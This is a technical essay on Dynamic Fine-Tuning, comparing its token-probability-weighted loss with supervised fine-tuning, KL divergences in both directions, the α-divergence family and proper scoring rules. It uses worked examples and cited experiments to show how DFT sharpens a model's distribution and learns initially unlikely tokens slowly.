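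In the same experiment, perplexity on unseen text (the exponential of the average log loss) rose from 29.25 under log loss to 110.58 under the constant reward. Since the entropy of the data is fixed, forward KL rose by 1.33 nats per token. The model had moved far from the forward KL optimum, while its questions improved slightly. This would be expected if the weights turned the objective into reverse KL, but also with any loss that gives little weight to unlikely tokens.

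### A distance with no direction

Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, derived the weight without using reverse KL. The total variation distance between two distributions is

TV(q, p) = ½ Σ |q − p| = 1 − Σ min(q, p).

Total variation distance is symmetric and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Because it cannot exceed 1, a few strange demonstrations can have only a limited effect on the fit. In one experiment, a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks settled on the larger peak under total variation, but spread over both under forward KL. Reverse KL is therefore not the only divergence that can produce mode-seeking behaviour in a model of limited capacity.

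To train a language model this way, they prove two inequalities. First, the distance between distributions over whole responses is at most the sum of the distances between next-token distributions, averaged over text from the data. Second, the distance at one position is at most the average distance between the model's distribution and the one-hot targets for tokens drawn from the data. For a one-hot target, this distance is 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the target token, and DFT follows the gradient of this loss. Conditioning on demonstrated text is valid here because the upper bound in the first inequality is an average over that text.

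I would call this the cleanest of the derivations

, since each step is a proved inequality. The weakness is how loose the bound can be. Consider a model that matches the source in the running example perfectly. Its true distance is 0, but the bound is 0.501. A model that always writes "is" has a true distance of 0.5005 and a bound of 0.5005. The bound is slightly lower for the model that has dropped half the data. It is tight when the source has only one possible next token, and gets looser as the source's entropy grows, which Ji and colleagues describe as the variance of the one-hot target. Their method, TaiLr, reduces the variance by mixing the model's own distribution into the target. The weight becomes

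p / (γ + (1 − γ) p),

which is DFT's weight at γ = 1 and SFT's at γ = 0.

### A lower bound on reward

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, interpret DFT as a better approximation to reinforcement learning than SFT. The reward is 1 when the model reproduces a demonstration and 0 otherwise. Their argument uses the fact that u ≥ 1 + log u for every positive u, with equality only at u = 1. For any auxiliary distribution s over the demonstrations, setting u = p/s gives

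expected reward ≥ Σ s (1 + log p − log s).

If s is the data distribution q, the only part that depends on the model is Σ q log p, and maximising it is SFT. If s is proportional to q times the model's current probability, held constant by a stop-gradient, the result is DFT with whole-response weights. Zhu and colleagues prove that Σ s log p is larger for DFT's choice of s than for SFT's whenever the demonstrations have unequal probabilities under the model. They conclude that DFT's bound is strictly tighter.

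The proof leaves out the rest of the bound, Σ s (1 − log s). This term doesn't affect a training step, because s is constant during the step, but it differs between the two methods, so a comparison of the bounds has to include it. Suppose a source gives only two responses, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and both count as demonstrations. If the model matches the source exactly, the expected reward is 1.

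| | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary distribution s | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.94, 0.06 |
| Σ s log p, the part in the proof | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| Full lower bound | 1.00 | 0.92 |

In this case, DFT's bound is tighter than SFT's on the part used in the proof but looser overall. If the model's probabilities are instead 0.2 and 0.8, the opposite of the source's, DFT's full bound is the tighter one, at 0.78 compared with 0.17 for SFT. The theorem therefore holds for the full bounds in some cases but not in general.

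DFT's link to this reward does not depend on a bound, since whole-response weighting follows the exact gradient of the expected reward when each prompt has one demonstration. But this link to reinforcement learning does not by itself establish a link to reverse KL. Reinforcement learning minimises a reverse KL when the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and DFT has no such penalty. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) describes how, as the penalty shrinks, the target distribution approaches the starting model with all incorrect responses removed. When the penalty reaches zero, the reverse KL is undefined and nothing in the objective preserves diversity.

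### Where the α family ends

If the demonstration is the only response that earns a reward, the filtered target is one-hot. The reverse KL to a one-hot target is infinite unless p = 1, because the model gives some probability to tokens that the target rules out. If the target instead gives each of those tokens a small probability ε, the reverse KL grows like (1 − p) log(1/ε) as ε → 0. The factor 1 − p gives the closest formal connection between DFT and reverse KL.

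The α-divergences form a continuous family between the two KL directions. With α running the way Kruszewski and colleagues have it,

D_α = (1 − Σ p^α q^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α)), for α between 0 and 1.

This tends to forward KL as α approaches 0 and to reverse KL as α approaches 1. The label is a matter of convention: Wang (2025), in *APO*, writes the same family with the ends exchanged. For a one-hot target, the sum has a single term, p^α, where p is the probability of the demonstrated token. So

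D_α = (1 − p^α) / (α(1 − α)), and (1 − α) D_α = (1 − p^α) / α.

The right-hand side is the family of losses from *Beyond Log Likelihood*. It approaches SFT's loss as α approaches 0 and equals DFT's loss, 1 − p, at α = 1. The values below are for a demonstrated token with probability 0.5.

| α | Divergence D_α | Rescaled loss, (1 − α) D_α |
|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 0.59 |
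| 0.9 | 5.16 | 0.52 |
| 0.99 | 50.15 | 0.50 |
| approaching 1 | infinite | 0.50 |

The divergence splits into two parts. At α = 0.99, tokens other than the demonstrated one contribute 50 of the 50.15, because the model puts half of its probability on them and each unit of probability there adds 1/(1 − α) = 100. The demonstrated token contributes the remaining 0.15. As α approaches 1, its contribution tends to p log p − p + 1, which never exceeds 1, so multiplying by 1 − α makes it vanish. The rescaling therefore removes the only part that still contained a logarithm and leaves a fixed penalty per unit of probability on the other tokens.

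The connection to reverse KL also holds only for single tokens, not for the source distribution q that produced them. With forward KL, averaging KL(one-hot‖p) over tokens drawn from q gives KL(q‖p) plus a constant, so training on samples amounts to training on the source. With reverse KL, the average over one-hot targets is infinite even when KL(p‖q) is finite. Rescaling the one-hot divergences and then averaging gives 1 − Σ q p, but applying the same rescaling to the divergence from q gives zero in the limit for any model, as long as q has no exact zeros. So 1 − p is a rescaled limit of reverse KL to each demonstrated token, but its average is not a rescaled reverse KL to the data. For α > 1, even the single-token connection fails, because the divergence from a one-hot target is infinite while the loss is finite.

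### Three gradients

Write A for the expected accuracy, Σ q p. At a single position, the gradients on the logit of token v are

forward KL: p(v) − q(v);
reverse KL: p(v) · [log(p(v)/q(v)) − KL(p‖q)];
expected accuracy, as the loss 1 − A: p(v) · [A − q(v)].

The last of these is DFT's gradient averaged over demonstrated tokens. Like the reverse KL gradient, it has a factor of p(v), which shrinks the gradient on unlikely tokens, but the terms in brackets differ. Reverse KL compares the model's probability for the token with the data's. Expected accuracy instead compares the data's probability with A, which is the same for every token, so its bracket does not show whether the model already gives this token too much or too little probability.

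This matters a lot for the concentrated model, which nearly always writes "is". Training moves against the gradient, so a logit falls when its gradient is positive and rises when its gradient is negative.

| Word | Data, q | Model, p | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is" | 0.4995 | 0.989 | 0.49 | 0.046 | −0.0005 |
| "equals" | 0.4995 | 0.010 | −0.49 | −0.045 | −0.000005 |
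| "weighs" | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | −0.0006 | 0.0005 |

Of the two good words, forward and reverse KL both lower the probability of "is" and raise that of "equals", and forward KL does so about ten times as strongly. Expected accuracy raises both probabilities, but it raises that of "is" about a hundred times as strongly as that of "equals", even though "is" already has twice the probability it should have.

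Most of the difference comes from the entropy term that the first derivation left out. The reverse cross-entropy, which lacks only that term, has a gradient of −0.00006 on "equals", about 700 times weaker than the reverse KL gradient. Replacing log q with q makes it another 12 times weaker. All three gradients contain the factor p(v), so it cannot explain the change of sign on "is".

DFT is therefore better described as maximising expected accuracy on demonstrated text than as minimising a reverse KL. It does behave like reverse KL on tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and people usually base the comparison on those tokens.

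| Property | Reverse KL, KL(p‖q) | DFT |
|---|---|---|
| Factor p(v) in the logit gradient | Yes | Yes |
| Limited cost for dropping a mode | Yes | Yes |
| Unlimited cost for writing what the data never contain | Yes | No, the cost is at most 1 per token |
| log(p/q) in the gradient | Yes | No |
| Entropy term that favours a wider distribution | Yes | No |
| Zero gradient whenever p = q | Yes | No |
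| Different value if p and q change places | Yes | No, at a single position |
| Source of the preceding text | The model | The demonstrations |
| Needs q for text the model writes | Yes | No |

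## Where does training end when several continuations are valid?

DFT's gradient is not zero when the model matches the data, so DFT moves a model away from p = q. In a slightly changed version of the running example, the source continues "Twelve divided by four" with "is" 60% of the time and "equals" the other 40%, so q = (0.6, 0.4). Both words are correct, and a faithful model would use each at the source's rate.

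The table gives the average push on the logit of "is" for three models. A positive number means training makes "is" more likely. The push on "equals" has the same size and the opposite sign.

| Model's probabilities for "is" and "equals" | SFT (forward KL) | Reverse KL | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.032 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.048 |
| 0.95, 0.05 | −0.35 | −0.12 | 0.0095 |

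SFT and reverse KL both converge to the source's probabilities, whether the model's probability for a word starts too high or too low. DFT raises the probability of "is" in every row, including the last, where it is already far too high.

SFT and DFT differ in how strongly each demonstration pushes the model. Under SFT, at p = q = 0.6, each demonstration of "is" pushes the model toward "is" with strength 0.4, and each demonstration of "equals" pushes it away with strength 0.6. The stronger push from "equals" exactly makes up for its rarity, because 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.4 × 0.6. Under DFT, both pushes have strength p(1 − p) = 0.24, so only the words' frequencies matter, and the net push toward "is" is 0.6 × 0.24 − 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.048. With two options, DFT keeps pushing the model toward the more frequent word, here "is", however likely that word has already become.

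Expected accuracy gives the same answer. If the model gives "is" probability p, its expected accuracy is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p. A model that matches the source scores 0.52, and a model that always writes "is" scores 0.60. The score is a straight line in p, so the best value lies at the end of the line. (In an exact tie the line is flat, and every split between the two words scores the same.)

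Sampling from a model at DFT's optimum therefore gives the same text as greedy decoding (always taking the most likely next token) from a perfect SFT model. Zhang and colleagues anticipated this in 2023, writing that training to convergence on their approximation alone would inevitably leave a model that can produce only greedy text. Greedy text is not always the most likely text. Suppose the source uses "is" with probability 0.6 and follows it with one of ten equally common endings, but uses "equals" with probability 0.4 and always follows it with the same ending. The most likely complete response then begins with "equals" and has probability 0.4, while each response beginning with "is" has probability 0.06. Minimizing reverse cross-entropy over whole responses would produce the "equals" response, whereas DFT produces a response beginning with "is" because it treats each position as a separate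 problem.

### Optima of the α family

SFT and DFT are two members of the family (1 − p^α)/α from *Beyond Log Likelihood*, and the members between them have optima between the two extremes. Averaged over the data, the loss is

Σ q(v) (1 − p(v)^α) / α.

Raising p(v) slightly lowers this loss at the rate q(v) p(v)^(α−1). At the best distribution the rate must be the same for every token, since otherwise moving a little probability from one token to another would lower the loss further. Setting the rates equal gives, for α below 1,

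p(v) ∝ q(v)^(1/(1−α)).

The optimum is the data distribution raised to a power and rescaled to sum to one. A power above 1 widens the gaps between common and rare tokens.

| α | Power of q | Optimal probability of "is" | Optimal probability of "equals" |
|---|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 (SFT) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1 (DFT) | no finite power | 1 | 0 |

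Small values of α therefore reduce faithfulness only slightly, and most of the concentration occurs close to α = 1. The formula also shows that the family's average loss is, up to constants, the α-divergence D_α between p and the sharpened distribution in the table. It is not the D_α between p and q, which has its minimum at p = q for every α.

At α = 1, training still favours the continuation that is more common in the data, but above 1 the outcome also depends on where the model starts. Li and colleagues note that the loss is convex in p for α up to 1 and concave from 1 upwards. When the loss is concave, the split where the rates are equal has a higher loss than the splits near it, so training moves away from it towards whichever side the model started on. For α = 10, a value that they tested, this split gives "is" a probability of 0.49 in this example. A model that starts at 0.45 for "is"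 and 0.55 for "equals" moves towards always writing "equals", although "is" is more common in the data. Weights that depend very strongly on the model's own probabilities can therefore make its initial preference permanent.

### Proper scoring rules

DFT gives up a property that statisticians call propriety. A scoring rule assigns a loss to a forecast once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if reporting the true probabilities minimises the expected loss, and strictly proper if no other report does as well, as is the case for log loss. Suppose a forecaster knows that the chance of rain is 60%, and the loss is 1 − p, where p is the probability announced for what then happens. Announcing a 60% chance of rain gives an expected loss of 0.48, while announcing 100% gives 0.40. This rule is improper because false certainty has a lower expected loss than the true probability.

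The problem is not peculiar to the weight p. Take any weight w that depends only on the model's current probability for the demonstrated token. When p = q, the average push on the logit of token v is

q(v) · [w(q(v)) − average weight],

where the average runs over tokens drawn from the data. The push is zero for every token only if all tokens that occur have the same weight. In a vocabulary of three or more tokens, a weight can meet this condition for every possible q only by being constant, and a constant weight is SFT with a different learning rate. Log loss is the only smooth loss on the demonstrated token's probability that is proper in general, up to scaling and an added constant.

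Every loss that weights tokens by the model's own current probability p makes the model match the data somewhat less closely. A weight that rises with p concentrates the model's probability on fewer continuations. Focal loss uses a weight that falls as p rises, so it spreads probability more evenly, and in this example it would pull a model that already matches the data perfectly towards an even split.

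The impropriety of DFT's loss matters to anyone who samples from the model or reads its probabilities as degrees of confidence. It doesn't affect a user who always takes the most likely token, because that token is the same at SFT's optimum and DFT's optimum.

### Each step multiplies the model by the data

An optimum says nothing about the route to it. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, describe an idealised route for DFT. Let p_k be the model after k steps. DFT's weights are constants within a step, so the loss at one position is

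−Σ q(v) p_k(v) log p(v).

This is a cross-entropy whose target is the product q(v) p_k(v), up to a constant factor, and it has its minimum when the model equals that target. If each step reaches its minimum, then

p_{k+1}(v) ∝ q(v) p_k(v), and therefore p_k(v) ∝ p₀(v) q(v)^k.

Every step multiplies the model's distribution by the data's. Suppose the starting model prefers the rarer word, with p₀ = (0.2, 0.8).

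| Steps | Probability of "is" | Probability of "equals" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The odds of "is" against "equals" start at 1 to 4 and grow by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 at each step. The starting model affects only the initial odds, while the factor from the data compounds, so the probability of "is" approaches 1. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that if one token is the most common in the data and the starting model gives it more than zero probability, its probability approaches 1 and that of every other token approaches 0.

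The model's initial probabilities affect how long training takes but not where it ends, contrary to the common description of DFT as a method that reinforces whatever the model already favors. Even a model that already matches the data moves away from it. Starting from p = q, its distribution is proportional to q², or (0.69, 0.31), after one step and to q³, or (0.77, 0.23), after two. Freezing the weights at their starting values would stop the process after the first step.

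The theorem makes two strong assumptions. It requires each step to solve its weighted problem completely before the weights change, whereas a real optimiser updates the model slightly and then recomputes the weights. It also treats each context as independent, as if a model could change its prediction after one stretch of text without affecting its predictions after others.

Dropping the first assumption changes the pace of training but, with two tokens, not which one comes to dominate. In the idealised process, the log-odds grow by 0.41 at every step. Under small gradient steps, they grow at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest when the two tokens are equally likely and low when either is rare. The ten steps in the table therefore do not correspond to any fixed number of updates of a real model.

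Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned models for one pass over 9,637 mathematics solutions (301 updates) and plotted an example next-token distribution at four points in training. Under DFT, nearly all the probability moved quickly to the top-ranked token, while SFT left the distribution comparatively spread out. The plot supports the prediction that DFT sharpens the distribution. It is weaker evidence about which token gains the probability, because the true q for written mathematics is unknown and the top-ranked token may have been the most probable under both the model and the data.

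### One demonstration per prompt

All of this assumes that the data contain several continuations of the same text, but fine-tuning sets often have only one response per prompt. With a one-hot target, SFT's −log p, DFT's 1 − p and every other loss in the α family have their minimum at p = 1.

A model with unlimited capacity and training time would therefore memorise the demonstrations under either loss. Any difference between SFT and DFT on such data must come from stopping early or from sharing parameters across contexts.

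Because contexts share parameters, the 60/40 problem returns even when each prompt has only one continuation. For example, a dataset might contain a thousand division problems, each with different numbers and one worked solution, where 600 solutions use "is" and 400 use "equals". If nothing in the prompts predicts the choice of word, a model can get the word right in every solution only by memorising individual problems. Until it does, training affects it much as if the thousand contexts were one context with q = (0.6, 0.4). SFT then moves the probability of "is" towards 60% on every problem, and DFT moves it towards 100%.

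With longer training, the model can also memorise individual demonstrations. Once the shared tendency has given "is" a probability of 0.95, each of the 400 contrary demonstrations pushes with strength 0.95 under SFT and 0.0475 under DFT, so the model can learn the exceptions one by one under SFT but largely does not under DFT. In a short run, the limit theorem is therefore a better guide to choices that the context does not determine, such as wording, than to tokens that the model can work out from the problem.

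This also explains how Hu and colleagues could sharpen a model so much in 301 updates. They used each solution only once, so the model could not memorise it through repetition, and what it learned about the next token came from patterns that many solutions share.

### A source with known probabilities

A direct test needs a source whose probabilities the experimenter has chosen. Zhang and colleagues used an artificial language in which each word depends only on the previous one, so they could compare a trained network's whole table of word-pair probabilities with the true one. They based some tables on word-pair counts from 5,000 web texts and generated others at random, with 10%, 50% or 90% of the entries set to zero. Vocabularies ranged from 20 to 1,000 words. For each source, they drew 50,000 training sequences of up to 500 words and averaged the results over five runs.

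The table covers the sources built from web text, except the one with 1,000 words described earlier. The distances are average Jensen–Shannon divergences from the true probabilities. The mixed loss combines log loss with the term that DFT uses, in the proportion that did best on held-out data.

| Vocabulary | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Mixed loss | Share of the DFT term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.00099 | 0.0039 | 0.00100 | 1% |
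| 50 | 0.0043 | 0.035 | 0.0043 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.0097 | 0.100 | 0.0097 | 10% |
| 500 | 0.0460 | 0.305 | 0.0453 | 50% |

When log loss fits the source almost perfectly, the DFT term doesn't help, and the best mixture contains hardly any of it. As the vocabulary grows and the fit worsens, a larger share of the DFT term starts to help, but the gain stays small. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, the gain is 0.0016 on a distance of 0.081, though that is several times the width of the 95% confidence intervals.

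An improper term such as DFT's can improve the fit by offsetting another error. A network trained on log loss from limited data spreads its probability too widely, and the DFT term narrows it. Training to the optimum would narrow it too far. For q = (0.6, 0.4), the optimum of the mixed loss is (0.65, 0.35) when the DFT term has a 50% share and (0.84, 0.16) when it has a 90% share.

However, the DFT term has less influence than the shares suggest. On random sources with 1,000 words and half the entries zero, the best share was 90%. Each word there has about 500 possible successors, so a typical probability is about 0.002, and the total weight on a typical token is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.002 = 0.1018. The weight is almost the same for every token, so the loss is nearly ordinary log loss. Zhang and colleagues make a related point about GPT-2, where the average token probability was between 0.017 and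 0.13, so the DFT term's gradient was weak.

They did not train any network in the artificial language on the DFT term alone, and the smallest share of log loss they tried was 1%. The prediction that pure DFT ends on the source's most common token therefore rests on the algebra. Training with no log loss would be the most direct test of it.

### Does the direction of the KL decide coverage?

The reverse KL column in that table is puzzling. Reverse KL has its minimum at p = q, as forward KL does, yet training with it ended between 4 and 10 times as far from the source. On the random sources with half the entries zero, its distance was 0.136 at 20 words, against 0.0007 for forward KL. At 1,000 words it was 0.685, close to the maximum of 0.693 for distributions that do not overlap.

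In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the direction of a KL divergence does not by itself determine how much of a target a model covers. They fitted two models to a target with two peaks. The first, a single bell curve, gave the textbook result: it spread over both peaks under forward KL and settled on one under reverse KL. The second, which had a separate probability for every outcome, recovered both peaks under either direction within 400 steps.

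The networks of Zhang and colleagues were fairly flexible too, and reverse KL still failed, perhaps partly because of how they computed it. They used Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces a random choice with a smooth approximation, so that gradients could pass through the network's own samples. Training could have stopped far from the minimum because of errors in the approximation, or because some words disappeared early from those samples. The experiment cannot separate these causes from the direction of the divergence, but it does show that training with forward and reverse KL can give different results even when both have the same optimum.

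Wu, Tao and colleagues showed in 2024 that forward and reverse KL share an optimum for softmax models, but found that they approach it in different orders. Early in training on toy data, forward KL fitted the teacher's likely tokens first, while reverse KL fitted the unlikely ones first. The team's toy models needed more than 50 epochs to converge, but the team trained its language models for only 10 or 20, so the order could matter in practice. Scores for overlap with reference answers were close. On three test sets, a small GPT-2 student scored 23.5, 16.6 and 19.3 with forward KL and 22.6, 17.9 and 19.4 with reverse KL. These scores are a weak measure of coverage, since a student that could produce only one good answer to each question could score well.

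*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) still repeats the textbook account that forward KL tends to spread out and reverse KL tends to pick one mode, but it states the condition of limited capacity only for forward KL. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* gives a more specific reason why reverse KL might miss part of a teacher's distribution: the loss can stay low even when the student matches the teacher poorly on non-target tokens.

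Reinforcement learning involves a separate choice of KL direction, for the penalty on moving away from the starting model p₀. GX-Chen and colleagues show that switching this penalty from reverse to forward KL changes the target distribution from one proportional to p₀ exp(R/β) to one proportional to p₀/(Λ − R), where R is the reward, β the strength of the penalty and Λ a constant larger than any reward. Under both targets, equally rewarded responses keep the ratio of probabilities they had under p₀, so switching to forward KL does not make an unlikely correct answer more probable relative to a likely one with the same reward.

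When rewards are unequal, the strength of the penalty, β, determines which response is more likely under the reverse-KL target. In one example, a response with reward 1 had a log probability 1.9 lower under p₀ than a response with reward 0.75. By the formula, the two should be equally likely at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. In the experiment, the more likely response did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, with the direction of the KL unchanged.

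Kruszewski and colleagues argue instead that reverse KL itself causes the narrow output of models trained by reinforcement learning. Their experiment tests the direction better because it fixes the target and varies only the divergence. The target is the starting model with all incorrect answers removed. The task is to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Divergences near the forward end gave the best coverage, which is the share of theorems with at least one correct proof in 256 attempts, while those near the reverse end gave the best accuracy on a single attempt. So in real models, the direction affects coverage even when the target stays the same.

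The two results are compatible if we separate the target from the path towards it. GX-Chen and colleagues describe what a perfect optimiser would reach, and Kruszewski and colleagues measure where actual training stops. GX-Chen and colleagues move some way towards this position in the abstract of their conference version. They held in the preprint that coverage depends primarily on other factors, but in the later abstract they describe the penalty as determining both the shape of the target and the divergence that training minimises.

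Reverse KL can also produce almost any degree of concentration without a change of direction. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation*, give weight λ to its cross-entropy part and 1 − λ to its entropy part. At a single position, the optimum is then

p(v) ∝ q(v)^(λ/(1−λ)).

Equal weights give p = q. With λ = 2/3 the power is 2, and the optimum for the 60/40 source is (0.69, 0.31), the same as for the α family at α = 0.5. As λ approaches 1, the entropy term disappears and all the probability goes to the most common token. The KL direction is reverse throughout, so the coverage of the optimum depends on how much of the entropy term remains, and DFT has no entropy term.

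An optimum may not describe the model that training produces. Li, Shen and colleagues set λ from the teacher's entropy, as 1 − H(q)/log V for a vocabulary of V tokens. For a 60/40 choice in a vocabulary of 50,000, λ is 0.94 and the power is 15, so the optimum gives the more common word a probability of 0.998. Yet they report that their students generally came closer to the teacher's entropy, so those students cannot have been near the optimum at such positions. A short run of DFT may likewise stop well before its limit.

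The dispute about direction matters less than it might seem for DFT, because DFT is narrower than the data at its exact optimum, even with unlimited capacity. Reverse KL ends up narrower only when capacity is limited or training is incomplete. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that in reinforcement learning the pressure to collapse comes from the expected-reward objective itself. In its analysis of idealised learning, the log ratio between two outcomes changes linearly, as DFT's log odds do when every step multiplies the model by q.

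The remedy proposed there is to divide each outcome's reward by its probability under the model, which makes the optimal probabilities proportional to the rewards. If the reward for a token is its frequency in the data, q, the policy gradient with this correction becomes

Σ p (q/p) ∇ log p = Σ q ∇ log p,

which is the direction in which SFT moves the model. The factor 1/p that prevents collapse here is the same factor that DFT's inventors identified as the flaw in SFT and cancelled.

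## Do tokens that start out unlikely ever get learned?

In the limit theorem of Hu and colleagues, the most common continuation ends up with all the probability, but the theorem can't be used to estimate how long a real optimiser needs. A token that starts out unlikely can take more than a hundred times as long to learn under DFT as under SFT, so in practice, saying that such a token is "never" learned means that it isn't learned within the training budget.

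### One token against one rival

Take a position where the model has only two options and the demonstrations always contain the first. Let p be the first token's probability. Under SFT, gradient descent raises this token's logit at rate 1 − p and lowers the rival's at the same rate, so the gap between the two logits grows at rate 2(1 − p). A small change in the gap changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

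SFT: dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)².

DFT multiplies both logit rates by p, so

DFT: dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)².

Time t is the step size times the number of steps, in the limit of very small steps. Integrating from a starting probability p₀ up to 0.5 gives the waiting times:

SFT: ½ log((1 − p₀)/p₀) + 1 − 1/(2(1 − p₀));
DFT: 1/(2p₀) + log((1 − p₀)/p₀) − 1/(2(1 − p₀)).

For small p₀ the SFT wait grows like log(1/p₀) and the DFT wait like 1/p₀.

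| Starting probability | Time to reach 0.5, SFT | Time to reach 0.5, DFT | Probability under DFT when SFT reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 6.6 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 2.8 | 54 | 0.0106 |
| 0.001 | 4.0 | 506 | 0.00101 |

Under SFT, a rare token's probability doubles about every 0.35 units of time. Under DFT, each doubling takes roughly half as long as the one before. A token that starts at 0.001 needs about 251 units to reach 0.002, which is half the total time it takes to be learned. During training, its probability would seem to barely change until shortly before it rose sharply.

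Wu and colleagues trained on 100,000 mathematics solutions in batches of 256, or about 390 updates per pass. Suppose SFT took one full pass to raise a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.5. DFT would need about 128 passes, or 50,000 updates. Real networks update shared parameters instead of individual logits, so these figures only indicate the scale of the problem.

Having many competing tokens instead of one changes little. If the remaining probability is spread thinly over thousands of tokens, both rates fall by about half for a rare token, but the DFT rate is still exactly p times the SFT rate. In the α family, where the weight is p^α, the time needed to learn the token grows like 1/p₀^α, so intermediate values of α make it much shorter than under DFT.

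Reverse KL has nearly the same plateau. If the data give the first token probability q, its growth equation is

dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)² · [log(q/(1 − q)) − log(p/(1 − p))],

which is the DFT rate times the gap in log-odds between the data and the model. With q = 0.5 and p = 0.001 the gap is 6.9, so the token starts to move about seven times as fast as under DFT, but still some 70 times more slowly than under forward KL.

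Pang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF-OPD*, encountered this plateau while training models to stop revealing certain facts. The teacher is a copy of the model with an instruction to refuse in its prompt, so a refusal starts out likely for the teacher and unlikely for the student. When the teacher made the forbidden answer less likely only at its first token or two, forward KL cut the overlap between a Llama 2 model's answers and the forbidden ones to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, while reverse KL left it at 0.74. When the teacher made the forbidden answer less likely throughout, both directions cut the overlap to 0.003. Pang and colleagues suggest that the vanishing gradient explains the difference, but they did not track the probabilities of individual tokens, so their evidence for this is indirect.

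### A plateau known from reinforcement learning

The DFT equation is also the equation for a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for the right token and 0 for all others. If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.001, reinforcement learning samples it about once in a thousand attempts and makes a full-sized update each time. DFT makes an update a thousandth of that size every time the token appears in the data, so the average update is the same. DFT therefore doesn't have to find the right token by chance, but it still learns slowly at first.

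Reinforcement learning researchers had analysed that slow start before DFT existed. In *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved that gradient methods using a softmax are unavoidably sensitive to the starting point when they maximise any expected value, a problem they call the softmax gravity well. They also proved that these methods unavoidably converge slowly when optimising log-probabilities, which they call softmax damping.

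In the two-token case, SFT starts fast but takes 51 units of time to raise the target token's probability from 0.5 to 0.99. DFT takes 54 units to do the same, and because its equation is symmetrical around 0.5, it also takes 54 to get from 0.01 to 0.5. The two methods are therefore almost equally slow once the probability is above 0.5, and they differ mainly when it is lower.

With three or more options, the one the source uses most often can lose probability for a while during training. Suppose the source continues "Twelve divided by four" with "is" 50% of the time, "equals" 40% and "makes" 10%, but the model starts out giving "is" a low probability.

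| Word | Data, q | Model, p | Growth of the logit, SFT | Growth of the logit, DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is" | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| "equals" | 0.40 | 0.69 | −0.29 | 0.061 |
| "makes" | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.063 |

Under DFT the logit of "is" rises, but the logit of "equals" rises about 30 times as fast, and "equals" gains the probability that "makes" loses. The probability of "is" therefore falls to about 0.001 before recovering, and "is" overtakes "equals" only after roughly 10,000 units of time. In this gravity well, training first moves towards an option that is good and already likely, then slows down there. The theorem of Hu and colleagues still holds in the limit, since "is" eventually wins, but a run of ordinary length would end with "equals" far ahead.

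Mei and colleagues proposed replacing the softmax with the escort mapping, which behaves better under gradient ascent. This change is harder to make in a pretrained language model because its weights were trained with a softmax.

The worst known cases in reinforcement learning are much worse than this. Li and coauthors constructed problems with at most three actions per state in which the number of steps softmax policy gradients need grows with the number of states raised to a power, and that power grows exponentially with how far ahead the rewards count. This lower bound does not carry over to DFT, because those problems involve sequences of decisions with delayed rewards, whereas DFT rewards each token immediately and takes the preceding text from the demonstration.

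### Measurements in real models

In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to unlikely tokens during DFT. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an older open model from Meta, on 10,000 multiple-choice medical exam questions from the MedMCQA dataset. They sorted the response tokens of 64 held-out examples into five equal groups by their probability before fine-tuning, then tracked each group's median probability during training.

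The median probability of tokens in the initially favoured groups rose quickly to near certainty, while that of the lowest groups fell towards zero. Wang and colleagues call this a rich-get-richer dynamic and attribute it to a feedback loop: likely tokens get larger weights, which make them even more likely. Early in training, the correlation between the tokens' current and starting probabilities dropped to about 0.8, and the average absolute change in probability rose to about 0.18. Both then stayed near those levels.

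In the same measurements with SFT, all of these effects were milder. The probabilities drifted less from their starting values, the favoured groups stayed further from certainty, and the model suppressed the unlikely groups less. Fine-tuning itself thus produces some of the polarisation, and DFT adds to it.

They also plotted the probability of every token in a single example at successive checkpoints. Under DFT, many probabilities that started high soon came close to 1, while many that started low stayed close to 0. SFT produced a less extreme pattern. The paper's text calls this example held out, but the caption calls it a training example, so it is unclear whether the model had trained on these tokens.

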